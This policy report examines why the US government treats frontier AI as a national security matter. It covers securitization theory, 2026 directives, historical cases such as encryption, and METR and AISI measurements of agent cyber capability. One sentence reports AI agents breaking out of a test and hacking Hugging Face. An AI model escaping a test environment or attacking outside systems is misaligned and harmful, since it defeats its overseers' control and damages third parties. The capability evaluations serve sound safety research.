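# Frontier AI as a National Security Matter: Why the US Government's Interest Rises as Agents Become Capable

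## What does it mean to treat frontier AI as a security matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. In the United States, these are private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell to schools, banks and armed forces. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order and a memorandum on advanced AI that both gave large roles to defence and intelligence officials. Supporters argue that a technology that can break into computer networks and speed up military work is clearly those officials' business. Critics fear that calling AI a security matter will let agencies and companies escape the usual checks. "Security" has several meanings, and whether a policy makes sense can depend on which one is meant.

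### The technology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can do many kinds of task, from producing text and images to operating a computer. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations try. Because the frontier keeps moving, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led mainly from Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold of model size or computing power. Its definition also covers specialized models and robots, but its analysis excludes military uses.

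An AI agent takes a goal and works towards it over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions agents that take actions on the web and hand tasks to other agents. This matters for security because someone who asks a chatbot how to break into a network still has to carry out the break-in, while an agent may do much of that work. People also have less chance to stop an agent's mistake before it causes harm, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

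Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model and needs only enough computers to run it. Some developers publish their weights, creating open-weight models that anyone may download and run. Researchers and poorer organizations benefit a great deal from this. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it without anyone monitoring them.

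Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Frontier models are an awkward case because the same skill often serves both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A bank would use a list of such vulnerabilities to repair its systems, while a foreign intelligence service would use it to break in. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

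### Securitization in the strict sense

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how something becomes a security issue in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Some public issues never reach government. Others belong to ordinary politics, where people bargain over budgets and rules. A few move beyond ordinary politics because someone has persuaded others that survival is at stake. They called this last step securitization. They treated declaring a threat as a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with betting, making a promise and naming a ship.

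*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out the parts of the theory. A securitizing actor, generally a member of the political elite, claims that some danger threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection. The referent object is traditionally the nation-state, but it can be anything from individuals to humanity as a whole. The actor asks for extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that ordinary rules or politics would not have allowed. An audience then accepts or rejects the case, and until it accepts, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

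In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who went on to found an AI investment firm, argued that the United States must lead in advanced AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read him as treating the "free world" as the referent object and rivals, above all China, as the threat. In the same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Such a programme would have been an extraordinary measure, but the recommendation was still only a securitising move, because Congress, the audience that would have to fund it, had not yet accepted it.

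Securitization theory applies to real and imaginary dangers alike. Wæver located security in how people handle threats, in a line that E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes. So saying that Washington has securitized AI does not imply that it invented the danger. Scholars who study securitization do tend to be suspicious of it, and Wæver himself warned that states may use it to expand their power without good reason.

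Stritzel (2007) found tensions and vagueness in the theory, and its idea of an audience is an example that matters for AI. It is unclear who the audience for a presidential memorandum is, since Congress does not vote on one. Trump's June memorandum on AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also orders a classified annex within 90 days. The public will not see the annex, so it cannot accept or reject it. The audience may be the officials who must carry out the orders, but if so, acceptance is a much lower bar than the word suggests.

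### The looser sense, and three neighbouring ideas

People who work on policy often use "securitization" more loosely, to mean moving an issue into the hands of security agencies. A transfer of staff and authority is enough, even if nobody proclaims a threat to survival. The other June directive, Executive Order 14409, fits this looser sense far better than the strict one. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". It expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and developers choose whether to take part.

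Imagine a company whose new model finds flaws in banking software. If Congress makes the company report its test results, that is ordinary regulation, like the rules for drug makers and aircraft builders. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI this way. If an intelligence agency takes over the testing, the issue has become securitized in the loose sense. It is securitized in the strict sense if the president persuades the public that the model endangers the country's survival and then uses emergency powers to forbid its release.

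Militarization is a separate process in which the armed forces turn the model into an instrument of war, for example to attack an enemy's banks. They can do this through a routine purchase, without anyone describing AI as a matter of survival. Nationalization means the state takes ownership of the company, which it could do for reasons unrelated to defence, such as rescuing a bankrupt firm.

### Four worries under one word

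Even in its loose sense, "security matter" covers at least four ways of seeing frontier AI, and official US texts from 2026 contain all four. One treats AI as a capability to acquire. For example, a naval intelligence office might buy an agent to sort satellite photographs of harbours because a rival navy already has one and the office fears falling behind. In its June memorandum, the White House told security agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay" and to close the gap between what the public can use and what their staff can use.

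Now suppose officials learn that an unreleased model can shut down water-treatment plants, and they ask its developer to hold it back. In this case, AI is a danger to contain. The threat is the model itself and anyone who might get hold of it, including a criminal with no state backing. The classified tests of cyber capability in Executive Order 14409 fall into this category.

In a third case, counter-intelligence officers warn a company that one of its engineers is copying model weights to send abroad. The officers are treating the model as a secret to protect. The White House memorandum directs agencies to offer willing companies help with vetting personnel, guarding data centres and resisting "distillation attacks", in which outsiders ask a model masses of questions and train a copy on its answers.

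The last worry is that the state depends on AI companies as suppliers, so an American contractor can itself become a threat. For example, a developer could change its terms of use during a crisis and cause a tool for planning air defence to stop working. The White House complains that earlier administrations let agencies grow dependent on single vendors. It wants to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.

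These framings call for different measures, some of which conflict. Open-weight models are the clearest example. An agency that runs one on its own computers has much less to fear from a supplier, but nobody can contain the model once it is released, and its weights are no longer secret. Wide adoption has a similar drawback, since running a model on more government networks gives spies more places to steal it from. Calling AI a national security matter is therefore fairly uninformative unless the speaker specifies which of the four framings he means.

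### The agencies

Four government bodies recur in this report. The Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of that department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center works on the security of AI systems. The other two bodies are in the Department of Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on dual-use goods, including advanced computer chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and evaluates frontier models in voluntary cooperation with their developers. The White House memorandum uses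 the term "national security enterprise" for the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. Because Commerce is a civilian department, moving model testing from CAISI to the NSA would be a small case of securitization in the loose sense.

### Two studies of official language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how far security thinking has entered AI policy by analyzing twenty-five speech acts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). Using the text-analysis program Atlas.ti, they marked passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. The code "security"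 occurred 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary".

They found two dominant kinds of language. Threat language identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and proposes precautions, usually through regulation. The contrast is sharpest between the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and Biden's 2023 order. "Militarization" accounted for 10.67% of codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Two of the twenty-five texts contained neither kind of language and treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

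Outside government, people often described AI as a threat to something larger than the nation. Most of the technical and scientific texts presented it as a threat to humanity, a framing scholars call macrosecuritization. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an agency's mandate shapes its language, and that the party in power may too, though they call the evidence for the party effect inconclusive. The point about mandates weakens their own numbers. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of codings in a Congressional Research Service report, but that report is titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so a heavy focus on military matters is expected. Some of what they counted reflects the subject each author had to write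 about. They prefer risk language, which they think fits better with ordinary politics and international agreement, and they worry that threat language feeds a race between states. They grant, however, that national self-interest can help everyone. A rule that made American companies guard their model weights against China would also keep those weights from criminals.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a January 2026 preprint, Guo and Zhang compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China for the years 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that appeared together within a sliding window of fifteen words. They then scored each pair, with zero meaning the terms appeared together as often as chance would predict and one meaning they appeared only together. Finally, they examined which terms were associated with "safety".

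| Texts | Term most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 0.517 | 975 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude from this and other measures that the three governments use the same terms to mean different things. The EU governs AI as a product that needs a certificate. American policy treats it as an engineered system whose performance agencies and markets can improve, sector by sector. China treats it as part of the infrastructure of social order, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If Guo and Zhang are right, all three governments could sign a treaty on "AI safety" while each meaning something different by the term.

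The American result is much weaker than the European one. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once falls inside fifteen successive windows, and fifteen is the count for both "robustness" and "reliability", the two words most closely associated with safety in the American texts. Those associations therefore seem to rest on a single use of each word, whereas "health" would have about sixty-five uses in the EU texts. The securitization label, which Guo and Zhang apply to all three cases, also seems to fit the American one poorly. The best-connected terms in their American network include education, employment and finance, which looks like ordinary regulation, unlike the enemies and arms races in the commission's 2019 report. The choice of texts probably explains most of this difference.

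Neither method can establish motives. An official may write "adversary" out of fear of China, to get a larger budget or because the word was in last year's draft, and the count is the same. Word counts also don't show what governments do. Guo and Zhang concede that policy texts record an ideal of governance that officials may not follow in practice. An agency can use the mild language of risk and still cut off a company's contracts, or warn of catastrophe for years without acting. Such collections also leave out classified documents, which may well contain some of the most unusual measures in security policy.

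The American texts are also out of date. Both studies use Biden's 2023 order, which was no longer in force when they appeared because Trump moved in January 2025 to end his predecessor's regulation of advanced AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June directives as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies were fairly free to act as they chose.

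## Why would the government's interest grow as AI becomes more useful for defence?

Washington may have taken a more custodial stance toward frontier AI in 2026 because the technology became useful to soldiers and spies. If so, officials will want more say over it as it becomes more useful, whoever is president and whatever his views on regulation. This explanation is plausible, but it treats several different government aims as one, and the history of earlier technologies supports the pattern for only some of them.

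### From usefulness to control

Suppose a navy tries out an AI agent that plans the resupply of its ships. The agent saves fuel, so other commands ask for it too. Two years later, the planners have rebuilt their work around it, and the officers who used to do the job by hand have retired. The navy now depends on the company that supplies the model, and few other companies could replace it. An admiral who was content to buy the agent like any other software now wants a guaranteed supply, because the company could go bankrupt or object to a war.

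If the agent keeps the fleet at sea longer than a rival's fleet, the admiral will also want to stop the rival from buying the agent or stealing its weights. This goal is separate from securing the navy's own supply. A navy needs a guaranteed supply of diesel, for instance, but gains little from trying to keep diesel from other navies.

The US government has acted both to secure frontier AI for itself and to keep it from others. Its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was largely about the government's own use, since the company wanted to rule out certain uses of its model. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

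Some evidence suggests that use leads to dependence. Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), traced relations between the American state, companies and researchers as aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography matured. In all three fields, companies overtook the state as funders of research, and the state came to rely on their products. For example, NASA and the Defense Department leased capacity on commercial satellites, and the NSA turned to private firms for secure communications equipment because they could build it much more cheaply. The government also tried harder over time, in all three fields, to stop companies from spreading the technology abroad. Leung predicted that AI would follow the same path, with export controls among the government's tools. That prediction has held up well, but three cases from one country cannot show that dependence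 caused the controls, since both may simply develop as a technology matures.

Usefulness alone clearly isn't enough. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula for deciding which goods deserve attention from the top of government:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

How strategic an asset is depends on its importance, externality and nationalization, multiplied together, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Importance is military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit to the country that the companies and military units involved don't take into account. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, and has nothing to do with ownership. Infantry platoons need the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy one,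 so no president needs to worry about it. Nitrates were strategic in the First World War because Germany needed them for explosives, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, and the British navy stood between the two countries.

Frontier AI looks more like nitrates than machine guns as long as only a handful of companies can supply it. If a dozen could, an army might depend heavily on AI and still treat it as an ordinary purchase. The formula describes when leaders should treat something as strategic, but they don't always act that way. Ding and Dafoe find that during the rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, American officials repeatedly misjudged which technologies were strategic.

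### An illustrative model

A toy model shows why a more useful technology need not attract more control. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Let u be the technology's value for defence, in any unit. Exclusive control, meaning that only the government and those it approves may use the technology, preserves a share e of that value, which would disappear if rivals had the technology too. Control also slows progress, because fewer people can improve the technology, and this loses a share s. Finally, control has a fixed cost k, for guards, inspectors and lawyers. The net gain from control is eu − su − k, so control pays when

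u > k / (e − s), provided that e is greater than s.

If e is no greater than s, control is never worthwhile, because any extra usefulness adds at least as much to the loss as to the gain. With k = 5, e = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 50.

| Defence value (u) | Value preserved (0.2u) | Value lost (0.1u) | Fixed cost (k) | Net gain from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
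| 60 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

So far, the analysis supports the intuition that governments have more reason to control a technology as it becomes more useful, but e and s may change along with u. Suppose the technology's value rises from 60 to 100 because companies sell it to millions of civilians and improve it with what they learn. Restricting sales would now slow progress more than before, so s might rise to 0.16. The threshold would then rise to 125, so control would no longer be worthwhile, even though it was at 60. Or suppose a rival builds its own version, so that exclusivity preserves only 0.12 of the value. With s back at 0.1, the threshold is 250.

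Defence probably benefits substantially from commercial AI. Ding and Dafoe observe that military technology now gains more from commercial advances than commercial technology gains from military ones, and that export restrictions often hamper a country's own innovation. If the Pentagon's best tools come from companies that depend on civilian customers, shutting out those customers would also harm defence.

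Wartime patents give rare evidence of both e and s. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, from radar to synthetic materials. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared these inventions and their owners with others. The secrecy seems to have worked, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war ended. But firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. Inventions that had stayed secret for a long time also drew fewer later citations, apparently because follow-on inventions were never made. Gross does not put the two effects on a common scale, so his results don't show whether e exceeded s.

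The model assumes that the government is a single decision-maker that weighs every gain and loss carefully, which is generous. An agency that guards secrets gets the credit for e, while companies and other agencies bear the lost progress, often years later. If the agency ignores s altogether, its threshold is k/e, or 25 with the original numbers. Between 25 and 50, it would impose controls that do the country more harm than good. Gross quotes a 1945 document that describes this habit in reviewers, who had a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave secrecy orders in force. So AI's usefulness for defence may lead the government to control it even where that is a mistake.

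### Four earlier technologies

Nuclear weapons, satellites, the internet and cryptography all mattered greatly to the armed forces, and the government treated them very differently.

| Technology | Who built it | When the state stepped in | Did control hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A wartime government programme | From the start | Yes against private owners, no against other states |
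| Satellites | The state and its contractors | From the start, with tighter export rules later | Largely, over American firms |
| Internet | Researchers with Pentagon funding, then companies | As funder from the start | Only on separate classified networks |
| Cryptography | Intelligence agencies, then universities and companies | From the 1970s, once outsiders were publishing | No, apart from the government's own systems |

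Nuclear weapons best fit the idea that governments control a technology because it is useful for defence. When officials lifted most of the wartime secrecy orders in November 1945, they kept the atomic programme's patents sealed, as Gross recounts. No private company has ever had permission to develop a bomb. These controls did not stop the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949. The case also can't show that usefulness was the reason for control, because nuclear weapons were equally dangerous.

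The US government had leverage over satellite makers that it lacked elsewhere, because aerospace companies depended on government contracts and, in the early decades, could develop satellites only with government support. Leung thinks this is why the government managed to restrict satellite exports against the industry's wishes. The same leverage may matter for AI, although frontier companies earn much of their money from civilian customers.

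The internet shows that a technology can be very useful to the military without coming under government control. It grew from ARPANET, which the Pentagon funded, and few technologies have wider military use. Yet companies built the public network, and nobody reserved it for the state. This may have been more luck than policy, since Ding and Dafoe note that military planners did not at first foresee ARPANET's benefits for the rest of the economy. The government met its own needs by running classified networks alongside the public one. In the model's terms, s was enormous, because an internet for soldiers only would have had far fewer people improving it.

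### Encryption as the hard case

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) claims that every dual-use technology that materially alters state power has come under government authority, whoever invented it, and that AI will too. The preprint takes the government's side against Anthropic. Encryption is the best test of its claim, because the government tried for more than two decades to control it.

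Strong encryption protects a country's own messages but also makes everyone else's harder to read. The NSA therefore wanted Americans to have encryption that wasn't too strong, and foreigners to have as little as possible. In 1977 the government adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, for use by civilian agencies and companies. According to Leung, the NSA first insisted on cutting the length of its key by more than half, which made the cipher far easier to break by trying every possible key. A year later the agency tried to impose secrecy orders on patent applications by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance researcher. Both men went public, and the orders were soon dropped. In the 1980s the NSA had Xerox suppress a paper by one of its computer scientists on how to make encryption much faster, but gave up after one of the paper's reviewers leaked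 it online.

By the 1990s banks and software companies wanted strong encryption, and anyone could download it in the free program Pretty Good Privacy. An industry count listed 288 encryption products from American makers and 210 from makers elsewhere, so a foreign customer denied an American product could easily buy one from another country. In 1993 President Clinton approved the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while third parties kept copies of the keys for investigators. The scheme failed, even though it was voluntary and its cipher was considerably stronger than the Data Encryption Standard. By 2000 companies had won looser export controls.

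Grogan grants that cryptography spread "beyond regulatory reach", and in the body of his preprint he limits the claim to "national security applications". The limited claim is true but says very little, because the government chooses the codes that protect its own secrets just as it chooses its other equipment. The broader claim is false. Cryptography is one counterexample, and ordinary computers, which have altered state power as much as almost anything in the past century, are another. Governments do still want guaranteed supply, which is why Grogan favours open-weight models that a government runs on its own machines. This would give a government firm authority over the AI it uses for military purposes, but every rival would have the same model.

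Encryption also shows that a government can fail to control a technology and still get considerable cooperation from the people who work on it. Leung notes that some service providers quietly cooperated with the NSA while better-known companies fought it in public. Many researchers voluntarily sent the agency their papers before publication, and it asked for changes to fewer than one in ten.

### Danger as the rival explanation

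Perhaps officials step in mainly out of fear, and a technology's usefulness matters little. Biotechnology is the strongest evidence for this. For decades the US government treated it mainly as a source of economic growth. Its value for defence was low by choice, because an international norm against biological weapons discouraged military interest. In 2001 someone sent anthrax through the post, and in the following years scientists published a series of experiments that others might misuse. The armed forces had not suddenly found a use for biotechnology, but new legislation followed, including limits on foreign researchers. Leung attributes much of it to these alarms.

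Patents from the Second World War support the same conclusion. Congress revived compulsory secrecy for patent applications in July 1940, weeks after the fall of France. During the war the Patent Office imposed it on roughly one application in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Most of the wartime orders ended within three months of Japan's surrender, although radar was still just as useful.

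The toy model can include danger by adding a term, h, for the harm that control prevents, such as accidents or criminal attacks. Control is worthwhile when (e − s)u + h exceeds k. If k = 5, a technology with no military value deserves control when h is above 5, but an extremely useful one may not if h is small and e barely exceeds s.

Usefulness and danger are harder to separate as explanations when the threat is another state. Leung names the perceived rise of China in space as the reason for tighter rules on satellite exports. The danger was that satellites would be useful to China, so it makes more sense to count a rival's gain as part of the usefulness account, under denial, and to keep "danger" for harm that would worry officials even if no rival state existed. Satellites then support the usefulness account, biotechnology supports the danger account, and encryption supports both, since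 the NSA feared foreign spies and the FBI feared criminals.

### Why control might accumulate

In *Locked Down* (2026), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht treats danger as the main cause of the government's interest, but expects its control to outlast each scare. In the pattern he describes, an incident alarms a senior official, who overreaches. Companies and commentators protest, and the government retreats, but not all the way. By his account, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up AI in 2026 because small banks worried about cyberattacks. The investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, then fought the first version of the resulting executive order and won only a short delay and a shorter period for government review. Leicht thinks the June controls on Fable 5 also had a lasting effect. The administration eventually accepted the model's release, but he doubts that any sensible developer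 will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

Several things make government involvement hard to reverse. Once officials see models before the public does, they will notice features that worry them, and they can delay a release without forbidding it, for example by taking a few extra days to return a call. If they ask whether someone could get round a model's safeguards, the honest answer is that probably not many people could, and not soon, which is unlikely to reassure intelligence officers. Secrecy also reinforces itself, because an agency that holds classified information about AI can argue that only it is qualified to decide. And some developers are frightened of their own products. Leicht points out that Anthropic, which he considers the leading company, is too concerned about security to resist government involvement as hard as others would.

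Leicht accepts that the government failed to control encryption, but he thinks AI will be easier to control. Encryption is mathematics that fits in a research paper and runs on any computer, while frontier AI needs huge data centres, which the government can find and inspect. The companies also rely on nervous investors, whom a hostile government could scare off. Washington needs the companies for its strategic edge and for the stock market, so Leicht expects it to keep them in business and expects them to accept extensive control in return. AI can also help to police AI, whereas encryption could not stop others from developing encryption. A government with the best models could use them to watch competitors, track the use of advanced chips and widen its own lead.

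The point about data centres is the strongest, but it applies more to building and running the largest models than to copying finished ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* likens AI to malware more than to uranium, because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt. Leicht partly agrees. He expects today's frontier dangers to reach open-weight models on consumer hardware unless someone intervenes, and he notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The situation resembles that of the 210 foreign encryption products. Washington may well be able to control the newest models but not the abilities that frontier models had a year or two earlier, and how useful that control is depends on how long a lead lasts.

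Mutual dependence is also a weaker argument than Leicht suggests. A government that relies on a few companies cannot ruin one of them as easily as it could ruin a minor supplier. That gives the companies some power to refuse its demands, particularly in a crisis, when officials need them most.

The mass release of patents in 1945 is a clear counterexample to the ratchet, since officials cut the number of secrecy orders from more than 11,000 to fewer than 800 by the end of the year. But Congress passed a permanent Invention Secrecy Act in 1951, and the NSA used it against Davida and Nicolai in 1978. Most of the restrictions had gone, while the legal power remained available to later officials. This supports a narrower version of Leicht's claim, in which authority accumulates and its use rises and falls. The 1951 act also gave inventors a right of appeal and required a yearly review of each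 order, protections they had lacked during the war, so what remains after a crisis can be milder than what came before.

The broad version of the claim is hard to refute, because after any scare one can find some new office or habit and call it a residue. To make the claim testable, Leicht would have to say in advance what would count as a full reversal. One candidate is a year in which developers release frontier models without consulting Washington and face no consequences.

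### How to tell the explanations apart

The timing of restrictions is the most obvious evidence of whether the government seeks control over AI because it is useful or because it is dangerous. If usefulness is the reason, restrictions should grow as the armed forces adopt AI, even in years without incidents. Restrictions motivated by danger should instead come in bursts after incidents such as the attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, a burst wouldn't prove that danger was the motive, because officials who already wanted control for military reasons may wait for an incident to justify it. Drafts of the restrictions written before the incident would show whether they had done so, but many will be classified.

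Models that are useful without being especially dangerous, or the reverse, would be better evidence of whether usefulness or danger drives restrictions. An agent that plans resupply for a navy is of little use to criminals, so if the government restricts who may buy it, usefulness is the likely reason. A model that helps amateurs make a pathogen has little value to armed forces that have renounced biological weapons, so restrictions on it would suggest concern about danger. Suppose also that developers found a safeguard that reliably stopped criminals from misusing a model. Officials who had restricted it out of fear of criminals could relax, but those who wanted to keep it from China would have no reason to. If officials kept every restriction but couldn't name a rival that the restrictions hampered, that would support Leicht's ratchet.

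Cyber capability is the least helpful evidence for deciding whether the government's interest grows because AI is useful or because it is dangerous, since the same skill makes a model valuable to the NSA and frightening to banks. Executive Order 14409, the most important AI directive of 2026, singles out models for that skill, so it fits both explanations equally well.

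## What can AI agents already do that matters to national security?

Researchers have measured AI agents' cyber capability better than their other abilities, although it is poor evidence of the government's motives. A tester can confirm automatically that an agent has taken over a network. No such check exists for an intelligence assessment or a battle plan, and armed forces publish little about their own trials. The public therefore knows much more about how well agents hack than about how well they do most of the work of soldiers and analysts.

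### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent that succeeds usually works several times faster than that. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

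p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two. An agency that needs dependable work should care more about the second number.

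A horizon also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

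*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled about every four months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

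In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates a horizon by finding where a model's successes give way to failures as tasks get longer. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and a model that solves nearly all the longest ones leaves few failures to fit a curve to. METR then has to extend the curve to task lengths for which it has no data. One faulty or unusually easy task can change the estimate a great deal, so almost identical results might give estimates of 30 and 60 hours.

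The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction. Progress can also be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

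A more serious doubt is whether the results apply to work that a computer cannot score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Models kept improving on tasks where a computer could check the answer. But when METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

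Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's own figures that agents manage far shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. His evidence covers two companies, and their staff presumably choose which jobs to hand to an agent, so it may understate what agents could do. His objection applies much more to intelligence analysis than to hacking, where an attack either works or fails.

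### Breaking into networks

AISI first tested hacking skills one at a time, with puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten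 attempts and was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

These ranges were easy targets. The models started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and received no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking alone, at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, time horizons would grow 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. Its estimates have the same weakness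 as METR's, because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also caps the amount of text that a model may process on each task, which makes models comparable but understates what an attacker with a bigger budget could achieve.

By the end of the year AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. They expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every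 run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
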